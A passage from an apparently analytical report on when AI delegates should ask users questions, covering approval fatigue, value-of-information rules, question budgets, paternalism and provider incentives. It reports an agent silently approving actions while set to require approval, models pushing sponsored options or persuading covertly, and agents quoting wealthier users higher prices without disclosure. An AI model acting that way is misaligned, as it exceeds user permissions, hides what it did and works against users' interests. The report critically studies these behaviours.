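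Age, disability and language also affect how burdensome an interruption is, but these studies provide little evidence about their effects. All six designers were between 22 and 30, and all of Yan's participants used English. Some effects are still fairly predictable. A screen reader user may have to listen to options one by one, while a sighted person can take them in at a glance. Someone with limited hand movement may be unable to hold down several keys, as one version in Chen and Gero's experiment required. A countdown puts pressure on anyone who reads slowly, including many older people and people reading in a second language.

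The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, require most time limits to be adjustable. At their strictest level, they also require that people be able to postpone or suppress interruptions, except in emergencies. A delegate could meet both requirements by holding its questions until the person asks for them. It could also read questions aloud, use simpler words or ask in another language, which would be much harder with a printed form.

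Lack of time is harder to design around. A parent with two jobs may need a delegate more than anyone else and have the least time to answer its questions. If the delegate treats unanswered questions as consent, that parent's profile will contain more guesses than that of someone with more free time. Designers should therefore check how well the system works for people who answer almost no questions, as well as for the average user.

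### What each remedy gives up

Many products still offer a choice between constant prompts and automatic decisions that users can't inspect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of the five relied at least partly on frequent approvals. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance, though OpenAI's settings now allow it.

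The most direct remedy is to let software filter some prompts. In Yan's study, AI review cut the number from 18 to 10 while blocking nearly as much overreach as asking about everything. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the person, but it judged only one fixed set of 18, and other reviewers may miss some. Filtering also makes it harder for people to know what they have agreed to. Michael and Roesner set Claude to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A delegate that filters its prompts should at least keep a readable list of what it decided without asking.

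Clearer prompts are another option. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, asks the user about the file an agent is trying to access instead of displaying a command. It also holds all changes until the user has reviewed them, so the agent doesn't have to ask about each one. Across 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed about as many tasks either way.

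This shows that a system can ask less without getting less done, but not that clearer prompts help people make better decisions, because a program answered the prompts in the tests. OpenAI's Codex also needed only 0.4 interactions, although its prompts displayed long commands. Reviewing changes at the end also leaves some of the work to the user. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent reversed the damage in eight but accepted it in three, leaving the user to catch it. A delegate could hold calendar changes and draft messages in the same way, but it couldn't hold a dinner that a restaurant has already cooked.

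Browser warnings provide better evidence about real people, and it shows that ignoring warnings isn't inevitable. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 percent of Firefox's. The design of the warnings may explain some of the gap, but Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, so its users may have seen fewer repeats and taken each warning more seriously.

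Even though Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, people who had to approve each action individually still allowed 40 percent of the overreach. Some may have wanted the extra actions. Almost nobody objected, for example, when the agent offered to call the airport to confirm the flight. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide which prompts to read closely.

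A delegate can also ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. For a trip to Lisbon, Ines could review the flight, hotel, transfer and museum tickets together, and notice that the flight lands after the hotel's reception closes. She would probably miss that if she approved each booking separately. The plan should list every step with serious consequences. If Muse had given Matt Robb a plan that included "send the buyer your address", he could have objected before Muse sent it.

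But approving a plan gives up some scrutiny of each step. If a plan has eight steps and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 34 percent, and a person who spends only eight seconds on the plan, as they would on an ordinary prompt, may well miss the mistake. A flight may also sell out or a price may rise, so the delegate has to come back if it departs from what Ines approved. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled later steps. For a long task, it may work best to approve the plan and then check one or two steps that later ones depend on.

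Standing rules should save the most attention when they settle requests without asking the user, because one decision can cover hundreds of cases. In Yan's study, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly didn't save attention. Every request for private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for private information, and only ten chose "never".

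When the agent then asked, this group approved 67 percent of the overreach it saw, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people with "never" rules didn't see those requests. But the group also blocked less overreach overall, and 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead did so because someone had approved them. People approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that they themselves had earlier said an agent should never carry out. Even so, people in all three groups felt similarly in control.

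Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the study can't show how people would respond after many more prompts. It does suggest that choosing "ask" is less cautious than it seems, because it only postpones the decision until the person is busier. Yan proposes showing people examples of what each rule would cover and how often they would have to decide.

Firm rules also cause problems. The "never" rules in the study blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, and an "always allow" rule can keep authorising purchases long after the reason for it has gone. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found no principled way to narrow such permissions once granted in any of them. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

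Narrower rules would avoid some of this. Yan suggests that after several approvals an agent could propose a specific rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues' warning applies here too, because Ines may have been tired when she gave those approvals and may be just as tired when she accepts the rule. The delegate should propose the rule at a quieter moment, show her the past cases it would have covered, and give it an end date.

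## Deciding which questions are worth asking

Filters, whole-plan approvals and standing rules can reduce the number of questions, but a designer still has to decide which to keep. A simple test from decision theory is to compare a question's likely benefit with the burden of asking it.

### A rule for a single question

Suppose a delegate is about to act on its best guess. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong and L is the loss if it is, acting without asking costs pL on average. If the delegate asks first, the person catches a wrong guess with probability d, but answering costs them k in time and annoyance. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

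p × L × d > k

The table applies this to three illustrative decisions, with k at 0.50 euros and d at 0.9.

| Decision | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery brand | 0.10 | €2 | €0.18 | No |
| Flight | 0.15 | €80 | €10.80 | Yes |
| Insurance renewal | 0.15 | €300 | €40.50 | Yes |

The delegate doesn't need a precise estimate of p for the expensive decisions. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.2 percent for the insurance, 0.7 percent for the flight, and 28 percent for the grocery brand.

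A delegate can still go badly wrong if it sets p close to zero. The question-asking agent tested by Liang and colleagues rarely asked once its notes were out of date, because they still looked clear. A delegate should raise p as an entry ages, for example with the half-life rule, and when the evidence is thin. Lu and colleagues use records that include evidence, scope and status, which would help with this. The delegate can also use its past results. If 6 of the last 50 guesses it checked with Ines were wrong, 12 percent is a better starting point than the language model's confidence estimate.

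L should include the loss from every occasion that the answer will affect. Buying the wrong brand once costs €2, but if the delegate would otherwise buy it every week for six months, the loss is about €52 and a single question is worth €4.68. One question about the standing preference can therefore pass the test even if forty questions about individual purchases would all fail it.

### Asking, acting or doing nothing

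Weighing questions this way goes back to office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned an email as the user opened it and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Each option had one score for when the user wanted help and another for when they didn't. LookOut weighted the two scores by its estimate and chose the option with the highest average.

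Suppose, for illustration, that acting scores 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0.1 if not. Asking scores 0.8 if the user wants one and 0.5 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.2 and 0.7. LookOut should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants an appointment is below 25 percent, act if it is above 67 percent, and ask in between. An unwanted appointment does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work. Lowering the score for creating one from 0.1 to 0 raises the threshold for acting to 71 percent.

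The simpler rule compares only asking and acting, so it suits tasks that the delegate has to carry out. For unprompted suggestions, doing nothing is often better than either.

Language models allow the same reasoning to be applied to open-ended requests. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent estimates how likely each of the user's possible wishes is and considers how the user might answer a question. It asks the question only if it expects the improvement in its final choice to outweigh the burden of asking. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also kept asking for longer when a correct final choice was worth more.

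However, the method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 when each question carried a penalty of 0.05, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored -0.96, when it could have scored zero by never asking. The agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help. That would be a serious fault in a delegate, because questions are most disruptive when a person is busy.

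Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also account for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and being corrected. In a question-answering test where users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and also needed fewer questions and corrections combined.

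Users in REVOIR's household test had hidden preferences about cooking, such as using non-dairy milk, and could not correct the agent. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. ReflectionDPO, a 2025 method that trains a model to ask useful questions, satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. More reasoning did not replace an explicit comparison of this kind, since ordinary reasoning agents in the question-answering test asked for very little clarification at higher reasoning settings.

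L should be lower when the user can correct a mistake. Suppose Ines can cancel the flight for free within a day, has a 70 percent chance of noticing a mistake by then, and would spend €2 worth of effort fixing it. The expected loss falls from €80 to €25.40, and the value of asking falls from €10.80 to €3.43, still well above 50 cents. But language models played the users in these tests, and a delegate will ask too little if it expects corrections that Ines never makes.

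### What each question costs the others

The rule treats each question separately, but all questions draw on the same attention. Suppose the delegate asks Ines about forty groceries in the same month as the flight and the insurance. Each grocery question costs 32 cents more than it is worth, so the direct waste is €12.80. But if she gets into the habit of tapping "yes" without reading, d might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 for every question. The flight question would then be worth €3.60 instead of €10.80, and the insurance question €13.50 instead of €40.50, a combined loss of €34.20.

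The size of that fall is invented, though the evidence of fatigue makes some fall likely. Spread over forty questions, it comes to about €0.86 each. This brings the cost of a question that month to around €1.36, so a question worth €1 should wait even though it passes the simple test. Economists call such an extra cost a shadow price, because nobody pays it directly. It depends on what else the person has to decide, and is close to zero in a month without important decisions, which makes quiet months a good time to catch up on re-confirmation.

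A delegate can choose its questions by working within a question budget, which is the number of interruptions a person will attend to properly in a given period. It ranks its possible questions by value and asks the most valuable first. It stops when the budget runs out, or earlier if the remaining questions aren't worth an interruption. It should also keep some of the budget in reserve for important decisions it can't foresee.

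In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such limits with eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. The table compares agents with and without a limit.

| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
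|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column overstates how well question limits perform, because agents complete many tasks without asking anything. A limit of one question loses about half the benefit of asking questions. Questions after the third added about half as much benefit per unit of attention as the average question, so someone who values their time highly would still be better off with a limit.

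Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent. A value-of-information rule adapted from Dong and colleagues didn't reduce it, so a designer should probably combine such a rule with a fixed limit.

Zhang and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the conversation they found more tiring was the one with the higher attention cost in 75 percent of judgments. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted these judgments almost as well as the full measure did, while the length of the questions predicted little. Ines may therefore be more bothered by a short question about something she has already answered than by a longer one about her daughter's school.

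Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent. The check removed 20 percent of the least valuable questions and only 5 percent of the most valuable. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

A delegate that asks well should also get a larger question budget. On telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. But counting the questions an agent asks doesn't show how much it failed to learn. In the shopping tasks, even agents without a limit learned only 31 percent of what the simulated shoppers wanted.

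These limits apply to single tasks with simulated users, so a designer can't use them to predict how many questions a real household will tolerate in a month. Zhang and colleagues also left out confirmations that the service required. Ines would have to read those too, so a delegate should count them against her budget.

*Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Wang, 2026) proposes an agent framework with a "friction budget" for users who seem to be growing dependent. In each session, the agent may hand the initiative back to the user up to three times, for instance by asking what they would like to work on, and present a counterargument up to twice. It may also ask once, at the start, what would make the session feel complete. After that it returns to normal, so that friction meant to reduce dependence doesn't make the agent unusable.

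A per-session limit would need adapting for a delegate that works around the clock, since three redirects a session could add up to dozens a week. Wang also has not tuned the thresholds that trigger friction or tested the framework with users, so there is no evidence yet that three redirects and two counterarguments are the right numbers.

### Batching, timing and settings

Batching spreads the cost of an interruption over several questions. Suppose 40 of the 50 cents come from breaking Ines's concentration and only 10 from reading and answering. Five separate questions cost €2.50, but five in one message cost 90 cents, or 18 cents each. At that price, the grocery question breaks even. A long batch can still wear her out, so the delegate should put the most valuable questions first and leave out the weak ones.

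Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced that year, gives users a new set of cards each day based on their chats, feedback and connected apps. Pulse delivers information rather than questions, but a delegate could use the same daily format for questions that can wait until evening.

An agent has to ask some questions early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the task. Sometimes this information concerned the goal, and sometimes the data the agent should use. The table shows the share of one benchmark's tasks that an agent completed at least once in three tries.

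| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was nearly as useful 10 percent of the way through a task as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30 percent. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data keeps its value until about halfway. That seems generous, since by 30 percent it was only three points better than no information. Some of these figures rest on few tasks, so small differences mean little.

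Left to themselves, agents asked questions late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent. Their first questions came, on average, 43 and 50 percent of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but the order of questions matters for any delegate. If Ines wants a family holiday, her delegate should ask whether the aim is to rest or to visit relatives before it compares hotels. It can leave museum tickets until later.

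The best moment to ask also depends on what the person is doing. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long emails before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut delayed its offer more for longer emails. If the user didn't respond, it showed an apology and disappeared. A delegate could similarly hold a question until Ines finishes a call, as long as nothing expires in the meantime.

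An event can make a question worth asking by raising p, the chance of an error. For example, a wrong choice of supermarket might cost €20 before anyone noticed. If p is 5 percent, asking is worth 90 cents. After a house move, p might be 30 percent, and the same question would be worth €5.40.

People should also be able to set how proactive a delegate is. LookOut's users could adjust its thresholds or switch to a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. In that mode, they could still have it mark when it would have stepped in. According to VentureBeat, Pulse lets users say what they want to see and when. A setting such as "ask me less" could raise the rule's k from 50 cents to €2. This would remove many minor questions but keep the ones about the flight and the insurance, which a general off switch would also remove.

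### One household's month

In the following invented plan, the delegate asks Ines ten questions over a month. It sends most of them in a short message on Sunday evenings and asks the rest when a booking or deadline requires it.

| Technique | What the delegate does | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Proposes three Thursdays of half-hour dinners, then asks which arrangement she prefers. Shows a Korean restaurant next to the usual Italian one when she is ordering anyway | 2 |
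| Re-confirmation | Asks whether anything has changed at home or at work, and whether the amount kept out of savings is still right | 2 |
| Expiry | Stops relying on an old guess about coffee and buys a well-rated, mid-priced one. Stops suggesting hotels in Lisbon now that the trip is over | 0 |
| Active choice | Asks her to choose an after-school class, say how large a repair the family could afford before it compares insurance, and decide on a donation in memory of her father | 3 |
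| Approval prompt | Shows her the non-refundable flight before booking | 1 |
| Reserve | Keeps two questions for surprises | 2 |

Expiry uses none of the budget because the delegate has a harmless fallback for each lapsed entry. Offering the Korean restaurant uses hardly any, since Ines is already looking at the screen. The dinner trial takes two questions, which is a lot for something so minor, but the answer could settle dinner for about fifty Thursdays a year.

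If the boiler breaks and the repair takes three questions, the delegate has to postpone another question, and it should choose the one about savings. By the interval formula, it should ask about savings roughly once a month, but even if the amount is out of date, waiting another month costs only about €50 on the figures used with that formula. An insurance renewal that goes through on the wrong terms could cost much more and last a year.

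The budget of ten questions belongs to Ines, not the household. Her husband can answer a question about Thursday dinners without taking any of her attention, but the delegate then has to count his questions separately. Ordinary purchases need standing limits, such as a weekly cap on grocery spending. Muse asks for approval of each purchase, so approving two or three a week would use up all ten questions.

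### If the delegate were always right

Under the rule, the value of asking depends on p, the chance of an error. If p is zero, asking is worth nothing, so a perfectly accurate delegate would never ask. It would renew the insurance, enrol Ines's daughter in a class and send flowers to her mother, making each choice as Ines would have.

Many people would gladly accept this for the insurance, but not for a decision that expresses who they are, such as the donation in memory of Ines's father. An apology or a wedding speech also means less to the recipient if the person giving it had no part in writing it.

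Deciding can also change what a person wants. Ines may start looking for a school with a vague preference for good exam results, then visit two schools and realise that she cares more about whether the children seem happy. A delegate could correctly predict her first preference and enrol her daughter before Ines formed the second. If it could also predict that change, it would choose the right school, but Ines would not have learned how to judge one.

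John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* in 1859. He thought that people exercise judgment only by making choices, and that someone guided safely along a good path would still lose something by not choosing it. This supports leaving some decisions with the person, however accurate a delegate's predictions become. It doesn't support asking about everything, since people develop little judgment by approving routine purchases such as crackers.

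There is experimental evidence that people value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants either chose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegated both choices to someone with different interests. Participants who delegated could set a minimum effort. The researchers found the minimum at which each participant was equally happy to decide or delegate, then measured how much money each of the two resulting gambles was worth to that participant when there was no decision to make.

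Suppose someone is equally happy to decide or delegate, even though they value the gamble from deciding at €8.40 and the gamble from delegating at €10. They are giving up €1.60 to make the decision themselves. A large majority of participants put a positive value on deciding for themselves, and on average they gave up more than 16 percent. They gave up more when the stakes were higher and, surprisingly, when the other person's interests were closer to their own. So a delegate that shares Ines's aims might not make her less keen to decide.

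Later experiments in France and Japan repeated and refined the method, and found that neither power over the other person nor independence from them explained the result. If that is right, the preference could well survive when the agent is software. But a laboratory game is very different from a year of decisions about dinners and bills, and its participants hadn't sought someone to make decisions for them. Sixteen percent of a €35 takeaway is €5.60, more than ten times the cost of a question, so a delegate that applied the figure directly would have to ask about every meal, which few users would want.

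An economist could reply that the rule needs only one more term. If v is what deciding is worth to the person, the delegate should ask when

p × L × d + v > k

For the donation, v might be €20, so the delegate would ask even if p were zero. For the heating bill, v is probably zero, and for a tedious comparison of phone contracts it may be negative. Bartling and colleagues suggest that their method could help measure concepts such as "individual autonomy" through people's choices. This reply largely succeeds, because Ines has limited attention and so can't avoid some comparison, even among decisions that matter to her.

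v is hard to estimate. A delegate can't infer it from Ines's acceptances, because someone who lets a gift go through may be content or just busy. Her own estimate may also drift. After two years of letting the delegate choose presents, she might say that choosing them is worth nothing to her, but the arrangement would have partly shaped that answer. Some people would also refuse to put a price on certain decisions, much as they would refuse to sell their vote.

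A designer can avoid most of this by asking Ines at the start which kinds of decisions she wants to make herself, and letting her change the list later. The delegate would bring her those decisions even when it was sure of the answer, and use the rule for the rest. If the list left too few questions for other decisions, the delegate could show her what it wasn't asking about and let her choose what to give up.

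## Who decides where friction goes

Ines might leave that list empty and tell the delegate that she got it so she wouldn't have to choose insurance, schools or presents. If it keeps asking her to decide because deciding is good for her, it overrules her clear decision to leave those choices to it.

### The paternalism objection

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Nudge*, develops this objection in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). He thinks an institution may well be acting paternalistically when it makes people choose even though they have chosen not to. For this reason, he thinks the common contrast between active choice and paternalism is often illusory.

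A shorter version, *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017), explains why. An institution is paternalistic when it doubts that people's own choices will serve their welfare and tries to change those choices for their good. Two common objections to paternalism also apply to requiring Ines to choose. One is that people know their own situation best, and Ines knows best how busy she is, how little she understands about insurance, and how much she would blame herself for picking the wrong school. The other is that people are entitled to make their own decisions, even bad ones, which includes deciding what to ignore.

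A decision to delegate can be a mistake, for example if someone gives too much weight to the immediate bother of choosing or overreacts to one choice that went wrong. Sunstein replies that people who reject paternalism normally treat such errors as a reason to provide information, not to override the decision. People may also delegate too little, since he cites evidence that they underestimate how long choosing takes and overestimate what they gain from it.

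The objection is stronger for delegates than for pensions because Ines, unlike the new employees who had to return a form, has asked a delegate to decide for her and may be paying for the service.

The objection applies when a delegate could act well without asking Ines, she would rather it did, and it asks anyway for her own good. Most of the questions a delegate asks don't meet those conditions. Asking which airport she prefers is a way to find out what she wants, which isn't paternalism on Sunstein's definition. Asking her husband about Thursday dinners isn't paternalism towards her either.

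### When asking is still justified

A decision to delegate can become outdated like any other preference. Ines may have let her delegate manage her savings when she had a steady salary and then become self-employed. That is a good reason to ask her occasionally whether it should still manage them, but not to make her choose an amount every month. Someone who once said "always ask me about flights" may also have tired of the questions. And Ines never asked anyone to decide whether her family cooks on Thursdays, so asking her about that doesn't override an earlier decision to delegate.

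The delegate can also ask a light question that leaves delegation open, such as "Would you like to choose, or shall I?" Sunstein calls this simplified active choosing, and finds it appealing in many contexts because people can still take a default. It meets most of the objection, provided that the delegate remembers the answer. One tap on "you decide" should cover a whole kind of decision, so that Ines doesn't have to repeat it for each of forty groceries.

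Some decisions matter because they restrict later ones. Sunstein allows for a possible exception when choosing not to choose amounts to giving up one's freedom. Mill's extreme case was a person who sells himself into slavery. Using a delegate might be a little closer to this than it first seems, for instance if the delegate held the only copies of a household's passwords or signed a five-year contract. But almost every decision restricts later ones slightly, so a designer who applied this argument broadly could justify any question. The argument better supports keeping delegation reversible and asking one firm question before a step that Ines couldn't take back.

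Sunstein concludes that the right answer depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do, which is close to the rule for when a question is worth asking. A question can still be justified because people value deciding for themselves, but on his view Ines herself should say how much that matters to her.

### A switch for friction, and whether it should expire

So people should be able to switch off questions meant for their own benefit. Ines doesn't have the same freedom with questions that protect someone else, such as whether to give a stranger the family's address.

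People tend to use such a switch when a prompt has just annoyed them, so the delegate should offer narrow versions, such as "for this task" or "for groceries". Otherwise a moment's irritation could stop the prompts for years. The coding user who turned off deletion protection for one job needed it to come back on when the job ended.

A general switch is harder to get right. If Ines has thought about it and wants to be left alone, a switch that later turns itself back on overrides her decision. If it stays off indefinitely, she may forget what she gave up. A yearly message seems a fair compromise: "I renewed your home insurance for €410 and chose four presents without asking. Shall I carry on?" If she doesn't reply, the delegate can leave the switch off for presents and groceries. It should start asking again about contracts that are expensive to leave, because an unwanted contract would do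 her more harm than an unwanted question.

### What the provider stands to gain

So far this report has considered only what is good for Ines. But the company that runs her delegate decides which alternatives she sees, which preferences the delegate asks about again and which it renews without asking, and the company may earn money from those decisions.

Mark Zuckerberg wants Muse to make money sooner through transaction fees and subscriptions, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*. Suppose a provider takes 2 percent of each purchase. Fifty Thai dinners a year at €35 each would earn it €35, while ingredients for fifty home-cooked dinners at €12 each would earn it €12. A question that led Ines's household back to cooking would cost the provider €23 a year, or €230 million across 10 million similar households. Subscription fees don't create this incentive, but a provider earns more from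 them when customers forget to cancel.

Advertising is the more familiar worry. Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations separate from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Dots require a more expensive plan than either.

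A provider shapes what people see even without adverts. In *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, Rijo (2026) describes an instruction file that the marketing company Profound says it extracted from Muse in September. Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. By default, Muse checks at most three shops on the open web. It drops products priced far above or below the normal range, and its top five picks must come from well-known merchants.

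These are reasonable rules for avoiding scams. Profound, which sells software that tracks how agents treat brands, warns that the file may have changed. Muse also shows little sign of favouring Meta's own catalogue. In Profound's small test of 50 prompts, the catalogue typically supplied about 95 percent of the candidates, but only two of the six products that Muse showed. Still, Muse may never show a good, cheap product from a small shop, and the user has no way of knowing. Products from Meta's catalogue are also the only ones people can buy without leaving the chat, so Meta has already made those purchases easier than others.

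### How a provider could misuse each technique

A provider could present a paid placement as exploration. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this kind of steering works. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table's detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

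| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

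Position had little effect, since people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, but the chatbot's persuasion had a large effect. A delegate that shows a Korean restaurant next to an Italian one is therefore a smaller risk than one that warmly explains why Ines would love the Korean restaurant. The stakes were low because participants got the book for free, and people might resist persuasion more when choosing a holiday.

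A suggestion is often enough to make a model favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by suggesting, but not requiring, that they prioritise certain airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Rates ranged from 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, so a provider's choice of model matters as well as its instructions.

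Asking again can become pressure. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has condemned repeated prompts that wear people down, such as those that offer only "accept" and "remind me later". A delegate could do the same by asking Ines at every renewal if she wants a partner's insurance instead. It could also question a decision she has just made. When users in the flight experiments asked to buy from an airline they named, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so about nine times in ten.

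A provider could abuse expiry by letting refusals lapse while consents last, which would produce false consent much as repeated cookie requests do. If Ines is busy and so agrees to one in five requests to share her purchase history, there is a 74 percent chance that she has permanently consented after six requests. If consents lapsed as quickly as refusals, she would be sharing it only about 20 percent of the time.

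Finally, a provider could add friction to cancelling but not to buying. The FTC accused Amazon of this in 2023 over its Prime membership. According to the complaint, people could join with one or two clicks, while cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. A delegate could create a similar obstacle by asking Ines to reconsider her priorities whenever she tries to cancel something, and the provider could easily defend this as an active choice.

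### Steering without a sponsor

An agent can also work against its user even when nobody has paid it to. In September 2026, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues published *Et Tu, Brute?*, a study of what they call economic misalignment. They gave 13 models a pool of 200 options in each of three areas: flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance and computer science PhD programmes. The models acted as agents for 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Depending on the test, an agent could look up these facts in a profile, read some or all of a ten-email inbox, or see nothing about the user.

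Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers compared the average price of the recommendations given to wealthy and poor users who made identical requests. Across about 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area with reliable data. The table shows the price gap for three models.

| Model | Flights, all requests | Insurance per month, all requests | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
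|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

The first two columns are ambiguous, because wealthy people may well prefer a better seat or fuller insurance. The last column is clear, because Gemini's wealthy users asked for the cheapest flight and still got recommendations averaging $336, compared with $128 for poor users. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. The worst result comes from an older model and shouldn't be generalized to the others, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction much more closely.

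Hiding the financial part of the profile almost removed the gap in flight prices, but hiding other facts sometimes widened price gaps. Hiding employment information raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. An inbox alone could also reveal wealth. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten, probably because it tended to open the financial ones first.

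The invented users were extreme cases. One kind of tax email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and the other a wage of $31,400, so the gaps between ordinary households would probably be smaller. Priyanshu and colleagues also tested single requests without long-term memory, and adding memory could make the problem better or worse.

For a delegate, the problem is an inferred preference ("can afford comfort") that nobody confirmed. An approval prompt wouldn't reveal it, because Ines would see a plausible fare but not the $91 ticket the agent passed over. A price limit works better. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models. This is partly arithmetic, since the cheapest flight cost $91 and an agent that obeyed the limit couldn't produce a gap of more than $109. A number is therefore a better instruction than "cheap", which sets no such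 limit.

### How far people trust agents with money

Public distrust might restrain providers. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Vogue Business survey in which only 31 percent of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their taste and past purchases. In the same survey, 24 percent trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72 percent said they wouldn't share card details. Some worried that they would lose control of their spending if purchases were automatic.

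More than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so many were judging something they hadn't tried. Use has grown quickly since. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that Muse went from 2.1 million daily users in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November. Many of these users may never let it buy anything, so both sets of figures can be right.

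Distrust can also give a provider a bad incentive. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advert made the assistant seem less neutral, so people trusted it less. A provider that wants people to trust its delegate therefore has a reason to disclose as little as it can.

### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

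| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label giving the reason for each alternative | Separates adverts from experiments | People may follow the advice anyway | OpenAI promised labels for adverts in ChatGPT; a reason for every alternative is a proposal |
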